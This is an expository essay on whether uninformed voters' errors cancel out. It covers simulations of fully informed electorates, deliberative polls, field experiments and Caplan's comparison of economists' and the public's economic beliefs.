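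They write that if leaders manipulate people's preferences, a government that responds to those preferences is "nothing to celebrate". But they don't think manipulation always works. Heavy publicity in the late 1970s and early 1980s failed to turn Americans against social welfare programmes and arms control, or to persuade them to support aid to the rebels in Nicaragua. These cases show that the public can resist a slanted message, but they don't establish how often it does.

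### Two sets of critics, and some replies

In *Reconsidering the Rational Public* (2000), the political scientists James Kuklinski and Paul Quirk dispute two defences of uninformed voters. The first is that their errors cancel out, and the second is that they can get by on mental shortcuts, such as following the advice of a party or group they trust. In *The Political Environment and Citizen Competence*, Kuklinski (2001) sums up the critics' objection to the second defence, which is that American politics gives citizens much less help than proponents of the shortcuts argument suppose.

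The two defences also conflict. If everyone had their own rule of thumb, some of the resulting errors might cancel. But useful shortcuts are usually popular, and people who follow the same bad advice make the same mistake.

Achen and Bartels (2016), in *Democracy for Realists*, complain that researchers often call voters' behaviour rational simply because it looks reasonable. For example, President Gerald Ford tried to eat a tamale without removing the corn husk while campaigning in Texas. The political scientist Samuel Popkin thought that Mexican-American voters could reasonably take this as a sign that Ford knew little about them. Achen and Bartels say they have no idea whether it was an accurate sign. The same complaint applies to Page and Shapiro's claim that the public responds sensibly to events.

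Achen and Bartels also reject the miracle of aggregation. When millions of voters misunderstand the same fact or fall for the same campaign advertisement, they write, "no amount of aggregation will produce the requisite miracle". Voters can share an error even if nobody lies to them. If official statistics or news reports understate the strength of the economy before an election, for example, voters will tend to err in the same direction, by judging the government too harshly. Achen and Bartels support their argument with estimates that people would vote differently if they knew more.

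Page and Shapiro would accept the arithmetic, and Achen and Bartels cite them on how restricted information leads people astray. The two pairs disagree about how often this happens and what to do about it. Page and Shapiro reply that if officials deceive the public, it makes no sense to take power from the public and give it to those officials. They would rather improve the information the public gets. This is a good argument for keeping majority rule, but it doesn't show that the majority is correct.

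A better reply to Achen and Bartels is that they and Page and Shapiro studied different things. *Democracy for Realists* is mainly about elections, and it argues that social identities and party loyalties drive votes far more than policy does. Page and Shapiro studied opinions about policies, which they found to be much less volatile than opinions about candidates. The thermostatic response of public opinion to policy is also hard to explain if people ignore what the government does. Still, someone can tell a pollster that defence spending is high enough and then vote for the party that wants to raise it.

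Other researchers have challenged the idea that individual opinions are unstable. Freeze and Montgomery (2016), in *Why we should be more optimistic about the competency of American voters*, used surveys that interviewed the same people several times in the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s. They estimated how closely each answer reflected a lasting preference, on a scale from 0 to 1, after removing the survey's own errors. The average was 0.77 in the 1970s, 0.80 in the 1990s and 0.90 in the 2010s. The opinions of people who knew little about politics were only slightly less stable than those of people who knew a lot.

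If this is right, collective opinion is stable partly because individuals' opinions are, and less of that stability depends on errors canceling out than Converse's early results suggested. But the problem of bias remains, because people can hold a lasting preference based on a lasting misconception, and measuring the preference more accurately would not correct the misconception. Freeze and Montgomery say only that the public's preferences are "perhaps" good enough for an accountable democracy.

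### Does the public still move together?

Most of this evidence comes from when American politics was less polarised. If Democrats and Republicans now learn about the world from different sources, they might no longer respond to policy in the same way, or at all.

*What moves (spending) mood?* (Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin, 2025) extended the study of social spending to 2019 and found that opinions on education, the environment, health and welfare still tended to move together, though far from perfectly. The average pairwise correlation was 0.55, and a single common factor explained slightly more than half of the variation.

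Public opinion also still responded to spending like a thermostat. With the size of the economy held constant, an extra $100 billion of social spending, in 2012 dollars, lowered net support by about 2.4 points. As in Wlezien's original study, people responded mainly to total social spending and not to the budget for each area. The response was clearest for health and the environment, and hardly detectable for education. As the economy grew, the public wanted more social spending.

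Van Hauwaert and colleagues also found that net support for social spending was about three points lower when a Democrat was president, whatever the government was spending. Wlezien had not found this in 1995. Allowing for the president's party reduced the effect of an extra $100 billion only slightly, to 2.1 points, so most of the response was still to policy. But some people seem to infer what the government is doing from the president's party. This usually works, since Democrats tend to spend more on social programmes. When a president does something unexpected, everyone who relies on the shortcut will be wrong in the same direction.

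In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Stimson and three co-authors argue that the thermostat model describes opinion on issues that divide the parties, while changes in cultural values produce long trends in one direction. The rise in support for integrated schools fits the second pattern better.

It is harder to say whether the opinions of the two parties' supporters still move in parallel. Kenworthy (2025) argues that Americans have sorted themselves more neatly into the two parties without moving away from the centre on policy. Sorting can mislead anyone who compares the parties over time. If a conservative Democrat becomes a Republican without changing any views on policy, the average Democrat becomes more liberal.

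There are also recent signs of a thermostatic response. AAC&U, an association of American colleges and universities, writes that the national restrictions placed on colleges in 2025 seem to have set off a backlash among voters who think the government is going too far. The association has a stake in that conclusion, and a backlash on one issue is much weaker evidence than a series of polls covering decades.

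Immigration is a clearer example of parties moving in parallel. Democracy Fund's *Pushed and Pulled* reports that supporters of both parties moved to the right on the issue during Joe Biden's presidency, Republicans more than Democrats. It attributes the shift to growing media attention and agreement among leaders of both parties that the border needed more security. The polls would have looked the same whether voters in both parties learned something true from those leaders or adopted the same mistake.

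## Estimates of what voters would think if they were better informed

Comparing people who know different amounts about politics might reveal a consistent shared error that repeating a poll can't. If ignorance only adds noise, informing everyone should not change which side has the majority. Nobody can test this by informing a whole country, so since the 1990s political scientists have used ordinary surveys to estimate how the public would answer if everyone knew as much as the best-informed respondents. They call the gap between that estimate and the actual result an information effect.

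An information effect can arise without shared bias, because guessing pulls percentages towards 50. In the earlier example, a poll showed 62% support for a policy that 80% of an informed public would favour. The cancelling argument passes the test if informed opinion favours the same side as the poll by a larger margin, and fails if it favours the other side.

That can happen even if nobody leans the wrong way. Suppose again that 40% of the public is informed and favours the policy by 80 to 20, while the other 60% toss coins. This time, the coin-tossers have different interests and would oppose the policy by 80 to 20 if they understood it. The poll still shows 62% support, but only 44% of a fully informed public would support the policy. The random errors cancelled, and the informed minority decided the result. So the miracle of aggregation also requires informed voters to want roughly what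 the others would want if they were informed.

### How the simulation works

In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, Althaus (1998) looked for both problems in policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies, a long-running series of academic surveys. The surveys recorded people's opinions, their backgrounds and how much they knew about politics. In *The case for modelled democracy*, the philosopher Ahlstrom-Vij (2022) describes the kind of quiz researchers use to measure political knowledge. Respondents have to say what office a named person holds, which powers belong to which branch of government, which party controls each house of Congress and whether the budget deficit has changed. Anyone who gets every question right counts as fully informed.

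The first step is a regression, which estimates how opinion varies with knowledge and background. For a yes-or-no question it looks like this:

log-odds of support = a + bK + cD + d(K × D)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that a person supports the policy and the chance that they don't. K is the person's score on the quiz, from 0 to 1. D stands for a background characteristic such as sex or income, and the full equation has a c and a d for each characteristic. The last term, called an interaction, lets the relationship between knowledge and opinion differ between groups. Without it, the model could only represent learning more as pushing rich and poor people in the same direction.

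The second step is to set K to 1 for everyone and leave their other characteristics alone. A poor woman from the rural South who got two questions right becomes, in the model, a poor woman from the rural South who got them all right. The third step is to use the equation to predict each person's chance of supporting the policy. The last is to average the predictions and compare the average with the survey:

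information effect = average predicted support with K at 1 − actual support

The people who did well on the quiz are not a cross-section of the public, so polling only them would be simpler but could misstate what an informed public would think. Suppose that 60% of informed men and 30% of informed women support some policy, and that 80% of informed people are men. A poll of the informed would show 54% support. The simulation counts women as half the public, so it gives 45%. Ahlstrom-Vij similarly argues that when surveys use hard questions to filter out uninformed people, the remaining respondents may be better informed but are unlikely to be representative.

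One of Althaus's examples used a survey question about laws requiring a wife to notify her husband before an abortion. Support for such laws was 65.5% in the actual survey and 48.8% in the simulation. Among women, it fell from 61% to 41%. If about half the respondents were women, support among men fell from roughly 70% to roughly 57%, and the gap between the sexes grew from about 9 points to about 16.

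Guessing by people who would otherwise agree with the informed can't explain these figures, because it would have made the survey percentages closer to 50 than the simulated ones. Overall support was further from 50 in the survey than in the simulation. Most women in the survey supported the law, but according to the simulation, most would have opposed it if they had known more about politics.

### How much of the error cancels

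Althaus ran the simulation on 45 questions. The extra knowledge shifted opinion by about 7 points on average, and it changed which answer came out ahead on 9 of the questions. The public's preferred answer stayed the same on the other 36, which counts in the public's favor. But anyone using a poll to decide policy would not know which answers would change if voters knew more.

Althaus later repeated the exercise with more questions for a 2003 book. Ahlstrom-Vij reports an average shift of 6.5 points in collective opinion and 12.8 points in an individual's predicted answer. If ignorance were pure noise in Caplan's sense, the collective shift would be close to zero even if individual shifts were large, whereas the two shifts would be equal if everyone's errors were in the same direction. The collective shift was about half the individual shift, which suggests that roughly half of the effect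 cancels.

Suppose that on a typical question everyone's predicted answer moves by 12.8 points, up for some people and down for others. For the average to move by 6.5 points, about three-quarters of the public must move in one direction and a quarter in the other. About half of the error then cancels out, and the rest remains in the average as shared error.

The shifts did not all favour one party. Informed opinion was more favourable to involvement abroad but less favourable to military force. It was less conservative on equal rights and the environment, and more conservative about the proper limits of government. The collective preference changed most often on questions about the limits of government, where it changed on nearly half of them.

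### Presidential votes

Larry Bartels, whose later book with Christopher Achen rejected the miracle of aggregation, had already applied a similar method to votes. In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), he studied the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. His measure of knowledge was survey interviewers' ratings of how well informed each person seemed, on a five-point scale from very low to very high. In *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies*, Sekhon cites an estimate that these ratings are nearly as reliable as a battery of 27 factual questions (0.78 against 0.89, where 1 is perfect).

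On average, a voter's chance of choosing a given candidate differed by about ten percentage points from what it would have been if the voter had been fully informed. Bartels writes in *The Irrational Electorate* that this put actual votes about halfway between those of a fully informed electorate and those of people tossing coins.

The popular vote differed from the simulated result by an average of three points, so about 70% of the individual error cancelled out, compared with about half in Althaus's policy questions. One possible reason is that presidential candidates, unlike questions about budget rules or foreign aid, come with party labels and months of publicity.

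Three points can still decide a close election, and the remaining errors had a pattern. Sitting presidents did almost five points better than they would have with informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. In 1980, 1984, 1988 and 1992, the gap was too large to attribute to chance. We would expect incumbents to benefit if people who know little about either candidate prefer the familiar one, since nearly everyone knows the president better than the challenger.

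Other superficial impressions could work in the same way. Bartels describes research by the psychologist Alex Todorov and colleagues, who showed people photographs of candidates for governor and Congress and asked which ones looked competent. Those who looked more competent were considerably more likely to have won, even when people saw the photographs for only a tenth of a second. A follow-up found that the advantage was greatest among less informed voters. Uninformed voters who choose by appearance tend to favor the same candidate rather than choosing at random.

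Researchers have since simulated informed electorates in several other countries. According to *Why information matters in politics*, a guide to the method, a study of six Canadian elections found that one would probably have had a different outcome, and a study of six Swedish elections found the same of two. In one Danish election, support for the Conservatives would have almost doubled if voters had been twice as informed. Votes would have shifted within one of the two party blocs, so the change could have mattered a lot to the parties without affecting which side governed.

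Ahlstrom-Vij, who proposes using such models to decide elections, simulated how people would have voted in the 2016 British referendum on leaving the European Union if they had been better informed. The simulation used a survey of 2,194 people that included six knowledge questions. Support for remaining rose from 49.4% to 54.5%. Remain got 48.1% in the real referendum, so a shift of that size would have reversed the result. The simulation does not show that leaving was a mistake, since people voted partly on what they wanted from their country.

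The guide also reports that information effects on party preference and on opinions about immigration, same-sex adoption and gun laws shrank in the United States between 2004 and 2016. The study behind this finding presents it as evidence for a "post-truth" era, in which knowing more makes less difference to what people think. But knowledge could also be pushing Democrats and Republicans further apart. The two parties' shifts would then cancel out, shrinking the collective effect even if knowledge affected each person's opinion as much as ever.

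### What else separates people who know more

All these estimates use differences between people to predict how a person's views would change if they knew more. The model compares a rural woman who knows a lot about politics with one who knows little, and assumes that the second would think like the first if she learned more. But the two may also differ in intelligence, curiosity, or values that the survey did not measure, and these differences may explain both what they know and what they think.

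An invented example shows how badly this could mislead. Suppose a quarter of the public is informed, and 80% of the informed have strongly egalitarian values, compared with 30% of everyone else. Among both the informed and the uninformed, 30% of egalitarians and 70% of other people support some policy. Support is then 38% among the informed and 58% among the uninformed, or 53% overall. A simulation that ignored values would predict that informing everyone would cut support to 38% and reverse the majority, when support would actually stay at 53%.

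The obvious remedy is to measure more characteristics and hold them constant. Althaus already held many constant, including education, income, age, race, religion, occupation, union membership, party and region. Ahlstrom-Vij argues against adding to the list indefinitely, because information is supposed to work by changing attitudes, and a model that held all of a person's attitudes constant would rule out any information effect by design. For the same reason, Ahlstrom-Vij would leave out authoritarianism, a disposition to value obedience and conformity, even though it strongly predicts political opinions. People may be born with the tendency, but how informed they become could affect whether it develops.

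A sceptic can reply that authoritarian people may have been less interested in politics to begin with, in which case leaving the trait out of the model would attribute its effect to information. The right model depends on whether the trait or the information came first, and a survey that interviews people only once can't show that. Researchers using such a survey therefore risk hiding a real effect of information if they include the trait, or finding a false one if they leave it out.

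Newer versions of the simulation also weight each person so that the informed and uninformed groups have a similar mix of ages, incomes and education. *Why information matters in politics* explains that the weights come from each person's estimated probability of being informed, given their background. This makes the comparison fairer on the characteristics the researchers measured, but it doesn't correct for differences they didn't measure.

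Ahlstrom-Vij offers some evidence that the quizzes measure political knowledge. People who can name several foreign leaders probably know much else about politics, and simulated opinions shift most in groups that tend to know less, such as people who did not finish high school. Although this is good evidence that the quizzes measure knowledge, it does little to show that knowledge causes the differences in opinion. The model assigns everyone a perfect score, which raises the scores of low-scoring groups the most, so their opinions would shift most even if the true cause were something else that tends to accompany a high score.

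Panish (2025) makes a strong case in *Informed or Overwhelmed?* that ability is one such thing. People who know more about politics also know more about sport, shopping and the rules of the road, which suggests that a political quiz partly measures how easily someone learns. Panish used three American surveys that interviewed the same people more than once between 2008 and 2020 and included a short vocabulary test. Among people with the best vocabularies, those who took in the most political information had opinions that were more consistent along left-right lines than those who took in the least, by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Among people with the weakest vocabularies, those who took in the most had opinions that were about 6 points less consistent.

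The second pattern appeared on technical questions about the size of government, but not on social issues. Results on the stability of people's opinions over time were more mixed, and Panish does not claim to show cause and effect. But the findings cast doubt on the simulation's second step, which sets everyone's quiz score to the maximum. This in effect gives everyone the abilities of people who score well. More news would not give people those abilities, and it might confuse some people more than it informs them.

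Using American surveys that interviewed the same voters before and after a campaign, Sekhon matched each person who actually became better informed during the campaign with a similar person who did not. The two groups intended to vote differently in September, but by November the difference was no longer statistically significant. The result was much the same whether Sekhon measured knowledge by interviewers' ratings, general questions or questions about the campaign. In Mexico's 2000 election, however, differences remained on election day.

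Sekhon's explanation is that established parties, interest groups and news media give inattentive voters enough guidance to vote as their better-informed neighbours do. If so, Bartels's estimates for the United States largely reflect what kind of people follow politics, rather than the effect of information. But what someone learns in one autumn is small compared with the knowledge gap between a person who has followed the news for thirty years and one who never has. The study is also about votes, and guidance from parties helps much less when a pollster asks someone about a law they have never heard of.

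### Giving people the facts

An experiment avoids the problem of unmeasured differences. If researchers choose at random who gets the information, the people who receive it will be no more curious or egalitarian on average than the people who don't.

The political scientist Martin Gilens took this approach in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001). He suspected that general quizzes miss the facts that matter most for a particular policy. Someone can know who the Chief Justice is without knowing whether crime is rising or how little of the federal budget goes to foreign aid. When Gilens gave policy-specific facts to randomly chosen survey respondents, their opinions on related policies changed.

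The facts most influenced people who already knew a lot about politics in general. They were better at connecting a new fact to a policy, but many of them evidently had not known the fact beforehand. A simulation that gives everyone the opinions of people with high quiz scores therefore includes whatever mistakes those people make about crime and foreign aid, and could underestimate the information effect on such issues.

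In another experiment, researchers told people where the American parties stood on various issues. According to their summary (LSE, 2014), the information moved opinion towards the Democrats and away from the Republicans. The least informed people moved the most, and people who were already fully informed did not move at all. We would expect this pattern from shared bias, because if people's confusion about the parties had been random, correcting it would have moved about as many people towards one party as towards the other.

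Bartels, however, estimated a shift in the opposite direction, in which full information would have lowered Democratic candidates' vote share by almost two points. The two results could both be right, because the elections in Bartels's study ended in 1992 and knowing the parties' positions is only one part of being informed. But if simulation and experiment can give opposite results, it is risky to rely on either to predict which party an informed public would prefer.

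Recent experiments give more reason to think that facts can change political opinions. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports the result stated in its title and cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which evidence changed people's policy attitudes, belief in conspiracy theories and choice of candidate. It contrasts these findings with older research predicting that people would explain away any fact they disliked. Republicans' distrust of elections is also a clear example of errors that lean in one direction.

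A study by Ryan McKay and a colleague, described in the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party*, found that people given clear information about a policy were less likely to follow their party's position on it. Asking them to think harder about politics had no measurable effect. Better information about policies may therefore reduce the errors voters share because they follow their party.

Experiments are weaker than simulations in one respect, because the researcher has to choose which facts to tell people. Telling them that crime is falling will probably reduce support for building prisons, and describing a recent murder will probably increase it, even if both accounts are true. So an experiment can show that a particular belief matters, but not what people would think if they knew everything relevant.

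### A weekend in Manchester

Deliberative polling, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, tries to solve this by giving people a great deal of balanced information and letting them discuss it. Organisers poll a random sample of the public, bring the participants together, and poll them again afterwards. *Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, describes the first deliberative poll, in which 301 people from across Britain met in Manchester in April 1994 to discuss rising crime and what to do about it.

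Because the same people answer before and after, researchers can observe how uninformed people's opinions change after they learn more, rather than guess. But participants also spend the weekend talking to one another, and a persuasive member of a small group can change opinions without adding any facts. Luskin and colleagues tried to separate the influence of the groups from the effect of what people learned.

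Althaus objected, in Ahlstrom-Vij's summary, that a weekend is too short to make people well informed, because being well informed includes habits of thought and background knowledge that affect how people interpret anything new, and these take much longer to acquire. A deliberative poll therefore shows how ordinary people respond to a weekend of information, while the simulation estimates the views of people who have been paying attention for years.

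*Knowledge and collective preferences* (Sturgis, 2003) applied both simulation and deliberative polling to the same people. Both methods indicated that political awareness strongly affected opinion in a range of prominent policy areas. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people with little information use shortcuts to reach the same opinions they would hold if better informed. It also answers the broadest form of the objection to simulation, that knowledge has no effect of its own, because the deliberative polls recorded changes in people whose values and abilities had presumably stayed the same. Showing that simulations estimate particular opinions correctly would require the two methods to agree more closely on both the direction and the size of each shift.

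### Mistakes that informed people share

In these estimates, "fully informed" means answering every question on a short quiz correctly, which is a low standard. The British data in *Why information matters in politics* have four knowledge questions, and 15,667 of the 34,366 respondents (46%) answered all four correctly. Simulating a fully informed public from these data therefore means making everyone as knowledgeable as nearly half of the sample already is. *The Impact of Information Effects* (Althaus 2003) discusses a far more demanding ideal, which no survey respondent meets. Proposed by the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, it would require people to know even how it had felt to live with the consequences of each choice.

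High scorers can also be wrong about basic facts. Inflation fell from 13.5% to 4.1% while Ronald Reagan was president, but in 1988 most strong Democrats said it had got worse. The budget deficit shrank from $255 billion to $22 billion under Bill Clinton, but in 1996 most Republicans said it had grown. Bartels notes that such errors are often most common among generally well-informed people, apparently because they have paid closer attention to what their own side's politicians say. Raising everyone's knowledge to their level would therefore also spread their mistakes.

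The errors of Democrats and Republicans point in opposite directions, so some would cancel. The simulation is worse at detecting errors that everyone makes. Sekhon stresses that even if inattentive Americans vote just as attentive ones do, both may often be mistaken. If people at every level of knowledge overrated tariffs by the same amount, simulating full marks on the quiz for everyone would not change the average opinion, and the estimated information effect would be zero. Finding such an error requires a benchmark from outside the public, and Caplan used the views of economists.

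## What surveys show about shared economic misbeliefs

Separate polls suggest that economists and the public disagree about the economy. In 2000, 72.5% of economists mainly agreed that tariffs and import quotas usually reduce a society's welfare, another 20.1% agreed with reservations, and 6% disagreed. In 2002, 50% of Americans thought tariffs were necessary to protect certain jobs, while 38% wanted to eliminate them. But the two polls used different wording, and Caplan concedes that anyone who loads the questions in opposite directions can "find" whatever pattern they like.

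The Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy avoided that problem because both groups answered the same questions. The Washington Post, the Kaiser Family Foundation and a Harvard survey project ran it in 1996, with 1,510 randomly selected members of the public and 250 economists. The economists were randomly sampled from members of the American Economic Association who had a doctorate, worked full-time as economists and specialised in domestic policy. Caplan's *Sociotropes, Systematic Bias, and Political Failure* analysed 37 of the questions.

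In eighteen of the 37 questions, respondents rated a possible reason why the economy was not doing better as major, minor or not a reason at all. In seven, they judged whether something, such as tax cuts, was good or bad for the economy. The other twelve covered subjects from the price of petrol to children's prospects. Caplan turned most of the answers into scores of 0, 1 or 2, so a reason that everyone considered major would average 2.

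### Four biases

Caplan sorts the public's errors into four biases. He took them from complaints economists had been making since Adam Smith, then used the survey to check whether the biases were real.

- Antimarket bias is a tendency to underestimate the economic benefits of markets.
- Antiforeign bias is a tendency to underestimate the benefits of dealing with foreigners.
- Make-work bias is a tendency to underestimate the benefits of saving labour, and so to judge an economy by how many jobs it has instead of how much it produces.
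- Pessimistic bias is a tendency to overestimate economic problems and to underestimate how well the economy has done, is doing and will do.

The table gives one example of each from the eighteen suggested reasons, with average scores on a scale from 0 (not a reason) to 2 (a major reason).

| Bias | Suggested reason | Public | Economists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antimarket | Business profits are too high | 1.27 | 0.18 |
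| Antiforeign | There are too many immigrants | 1.23 | 0.22 |
| Make-work | Companies are downsizing | 1.50 | 0.48 |
| Pessimistic | Taxes are too high | 1.50 | 0.77 |

The clearest example of antimarket bias is probably the question about why petrol had recently become more expensive. 26% of the public attributed the increase to supply and demand, compared with 89% of economists. Most of the public blamed oil companies for wanting bigger profits. Caplan objects that this can't explain why petrol prices ever fall, since oil companies presumably always want bigger profits.

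The survey's widest gap was over "foreign aid spending is too high," which the public rated 1.53 on average and economists 0.14. Caplan also points out that people who worried about immigrants were generally pleased that more women were working, although both add workers to the economy. A general fear of competition for jobs would apply to both. He allows that people may simply have been embarrassed to complain about women. But the public's alarm about foreigners also matches the economic facts poorly. During the American panic about Japanese investment in the 1980s, British direct investment in the United States was always at least 50% larger.

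Caplan's standard example of make-work bias is farming. In 1800, it took nearly 95 of every 100 Americans to feed the country. By the late twentieth century it took about three, and the other 92 took other jobs. People who buy a washing machine don't worry about how to fill the hours it saves. But when a machine replaces a worker, the worker bears the loss while other people get the benefit, so the gain to society is much harder to see.

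The public was also more pessimistic than economists about family incomes. Respondents said whether average family incomes over the previous twenty years had fallen behind the cost of living (0), kept up with it (1) or outpaced it (2). The public averaged 0.39 and economists 1.14. The public was more pessimistic about living standards over the next five years, too.

The four labels are convenient descriptions but too flexible to be much of a test. The public complained more than economists did about high taxes and business regulation, which one would not expect from people who distrust markets. Caplan attributes both complaints mainly to pessimism. If pessimism can include any complaint about the economy, it can fit almost any result in which the public is unhappier than economists.

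### Could it be guessing?

Guessing can create a gap between the public's average and economists' without a shared bias, because it pulls an average towards the middle of the scale. If economists average 0.2 on a scale with a midpoint of 1, a public that only guessed would average 1 and look 0.8 points too worried, even though nobody in it had any particular worry.

A better test is whether the public's average is on the opposite side of the midpoint from the economists' average, because guessing can't move an average past the midpoint. All four examples in the table pass it, and so do the questions about petrol, foreign aid and family incomes. The two averages were on opposite sides on 19 of the 37 questions.

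On the other 18, the public and economists leaned the same way, and guessing could explain some of the gaps. For example, economists almost unanimously thought that more technology in the workplace was good for the economy (1.98 out of 2), while the public averaged 1.57. That is what the average would be if about 40% of the public guessed and everyone else agreed with the economists. But when asked whether "technology is displacing workers" was holding the economy back, the public leaned towards agreeing (1.26) and economists firmly disagreed (0.27). Similarly, the public thought on balance that trade agreements were good for the economy, but also that they had cost American jobs. Whether people appear to have a shared bias can therefore depend on which aspect of a subject a pollster asks about.

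The public can share a bias even if some people don't make the mistake. In an essay on the survey, Caplan reports that 47% of the public called "too many immigrants" a major reason for the economy's troubles, while 80% of economists said it was not a reason at all. Given the public's average of 1.23, roughly 29% must have called it a minor reason and 24% must have agreed with most economists. So the public was divided, but about three times as many people called it a reason as said it wasn't one.

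Another possible problem is that the public may use stronger words than economists do. Its ratings were higher on 15 of the 18 suggested reasons, and a habit of calling everything a major problem would produce that pattern. Caplan answers that people also make lopsided mistakes about numbers. Another survey from the mid-1990s listed six areas of federal spending and asked Americans to name the two largest. Foreign aid was the most common choice, named by 41%, though it made up only 1.2% of the budget. Only 14% named Social Security, which was the largest at 21.6%. If people had guessed at random, about a third would have named each area. The benchmark is the government's accounts, not anyone's opinion, so this is strong evidence of a shared error about foreign aid. It is weaker evidence about downsizing or profits, where no such figure exists.

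### Taking away money and politics

The economists in the survey differed from the public in many ways besides their training. Men made up 94% of the economists but 46% of the public. The economists' average income was between the top two of nine brackets, while the public's was in the middle, and they worried less about losing their jobs. Perhaps people in that position find it easy to be relaxed about immigration and layoffs, or perhaps economists are free-market ideologues whose answers reflect their politics.

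Caplan tested both explanations with a regression on the combined answers of the two groups. In simplified form, it was

answer = a + b(economist) + c(education) + d(income) + e(job security) + f(ideology) + …

"Economist" is 1 for economists and 0 for everyone else. The remaining terms cover party, race, age, sex, and whether the person's family income had been rising and was likely to rise. If economists gave different answers only because they were richer, more secure or politically unusual, b would be close to zero. But b was statistically significant at the 5% level in 31 of the 37 equations, when chance alone would produce about two, and at the stricter 0.001% level in 23.

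To measure how much of the gap remains after accounting for money, politics and education, Caplan took a person with the public's typical characteristics and predicted how this person would answer, first as a non-economist and then as an economist. For "business profits are too high", the predictions were 1.33 and 0.40. That gap of 0.93 is 85% of the original gap of 1.09. The same calculation leaves 69% of the gap on immigrants but only 41% of the gap on taxes. When the gaps on all 37 questions are added up, about three-quarters of the total remains.

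Political differences explain almost none of the gap between economists and the public. Among the economists, 38% were Democrats and 19% Republicans, compared with 33% and 29% of the public. Adjusting for party and ideology made the overall gap slightly wider. Economists worried less about downsizing and profits than very conservative Republicans did, and less about immigration and welfare than very liberal Democrats did.

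In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, Caplan calls the hypothetical people in this calculation the "enlightened public". They are the public as it would be if everyone had a doctorate in economics but kept their present income, job security, sex and politics. Althaus's fully informed public is similar, but is defined by a perfect score on a political quiz instead of a doctorate.

A doctorate also puts a person at the top of the survey's seven-step education scale, so the calculation has to raise the education level as well. The public's average education was 4.54, or 2.46 steps below the top. On taxes, each step of education lowers the predicted answer by 0.09, and being an economist lowers it by another 0.32. The predicted answer therefore falls by 2.46 × 0.09 + 0.32, or about 0.54, from the public's average of 1.50 to roughly 1.

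The enlightened public's views differ from the actual public's by 91% of the original gap between economists and the public on immigrants, 79% on profits and 70% on taxes. (The profits figure is lower than 85% because the book uses a different type of regression.) From results like these, Caplan concludes that self-interest and ideology explain at most 20% of the disagreement, and that economists' greater knowledge explains the other 80%.

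That division is generous, because the 80% includes the effect of general education. On taxes, education accounts for about two-fifths of the change. People who stay in education longer may differ from others in ways unrelated to what they learned there, just as people who do well on political quizzes do.

Nearly all the economists in the survey had high incomes, so the regression also has to assume that a modest income would affect an economist's opinions in the same way as anyone else's. Caplan writes that economists who drive taxis think like other economists, but the survey included only people who worked full-time as economists. Even perfect controls would show only that something other than money and politics makes economists disagree with the public, not that economists are right.

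### Where the groups agree

After Caplan made these adjustments, the groups did not differ significantly on six questions. On four of the six, their answers were close even before the adjustments. Both groups thought that poor education and job training were holding the economy back, that people saved too little, that the gap between rich and poor had grown over twenty years, and that a president had only a modest influence on the economy.

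On the other two questions, the adjustments removed most of the difference. The public was more worried than economists about regulation and more pessimistic about the current economy. But non-economists with secure jobs and rising incomes judged the economy much as economists did, so the disagreement about the economy seems to come from people's own circumstances.

Adjusting for income can also reveal a disagreement. On average, economists and other parents had the same expectations about whether their children would live better than they did. But it is harder to do better than a rich parent, and people with high incomes were less optimistic. Among parents with similar incomes, economists were more optimistic than the others.

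The public can agree with economists without understanding the issue. Caplan suspects that the public worries about low saving because it worries about most things, whereas economists have specific reasons, such as taxes that discourage saving. If he is right, the public agrees with economists about saving mostly by luck.

### From the public to voters

Many members of the public don't vote, so the survey could exaggerate the errors that affect elections. Caplan checked this by adding voter registration to the regressions. It made a significant difference in only one of the 37 equations, fewer than expected by chance. Being registered isn't the same as voting, but Caplan also found that the survey's non-economists were slightly better educated and slightly younger than actual voters. Education brings people's beliefs closer to economists' and age makes little difference, so actual voters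 probably disagree with economists a little more than the non-economists surveyed did.

Even the most educated people don't come very close to economists' views. Caplan estimates that their gap with economists is 81% as large as the average person's, compared with 127% for the least educated. If his benchmark is right, even highly educated voters share most of the error, which is a problem for the cancelling argument because it relies on an informed minority.

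Income had almost no effect on beliefs about the economy once Caplan allowed for education and other differences. He estimates that 44% of the poorest people and 42% of the richest considered tax breaks for business a major problem. If people believed whatever suited them, rich and poor people would make mistakes in opposite directions, and their errors might cancel. Political scientists have found that people mostly vote for what they think is good for the country. Caplan argues that this makes shared errors more dangerous, because selfish voters with the same mistaken theory would at least disagree about what to do. For example, a selfish owner of oil shares who wrongly believed that price controls would help the country might vote against them anyway.

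Ideology does divide people, so some of its effects should cancel. Caplan estimates that 81% of very conservative Republicans and 32% of very liberal Democrats considered high taxes a major problem. The average then depends on how many people are on each side.

The size of a shared bias can also change. The share of Americans who wanted to eliminate tariffs rose from 18% in 1977 to 38% in 2002, though they were still outnumbered. So the 1996 survey, while good evidence about Americans at the time, can't show how far the public and economists disagree now.

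### Predicting what will happen

Newer research asks people for predictions, which are easier to interpret than opinions about what counts as a major problem. *Subjective Models of the Macroeconomy* (Andre, Pizzinelli and colleagues, 2022) surveyed about 6,500 American households and 1,500 experts on what would happen after an unexpected rise in oil prices, interest rates or income tax, or an unexpected new defence spending programme.

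In the main survey, people predicted the next year's unemployment and inflation twice, first assuming that nothing unusual would happen and then assuming that a particular event happened. The difference between the two predictions is their estimate of the event's effect. Someone who is generally pessimistic about inflation will be pessimistic in both predictions, so taking the difference removes the pessimism. This improves on the 1996 survey, which made it hard to separate pessimism from mistaken beliefs about how the economy works.

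Two of the results look like shared bias. About 70% of experts expected inflation to fall when interest rates rise, but 57% of households expected it to rise and only 30% expected it to fall. On average, households predicted that a half-point rise in rates would raise inflation by 0.17 points, while experts predicted that it would lower inflation by 0.15 points. 51% of households thought higher income taxes would raise inflation, while 68% of experts thought they would lower it.

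The predictions about defence spending look much more like noise. Households were almost evenly divided, with 43% expecting the new programme to lower unemployment and 39% expecting it to raise it. The errors nearly cancelled out, yet households' average prediction was a fall of only 0.03 points, compared with 0.31 points for experts. A government that relied on the households' average would conclude that the programme had almost no effect on jobs.

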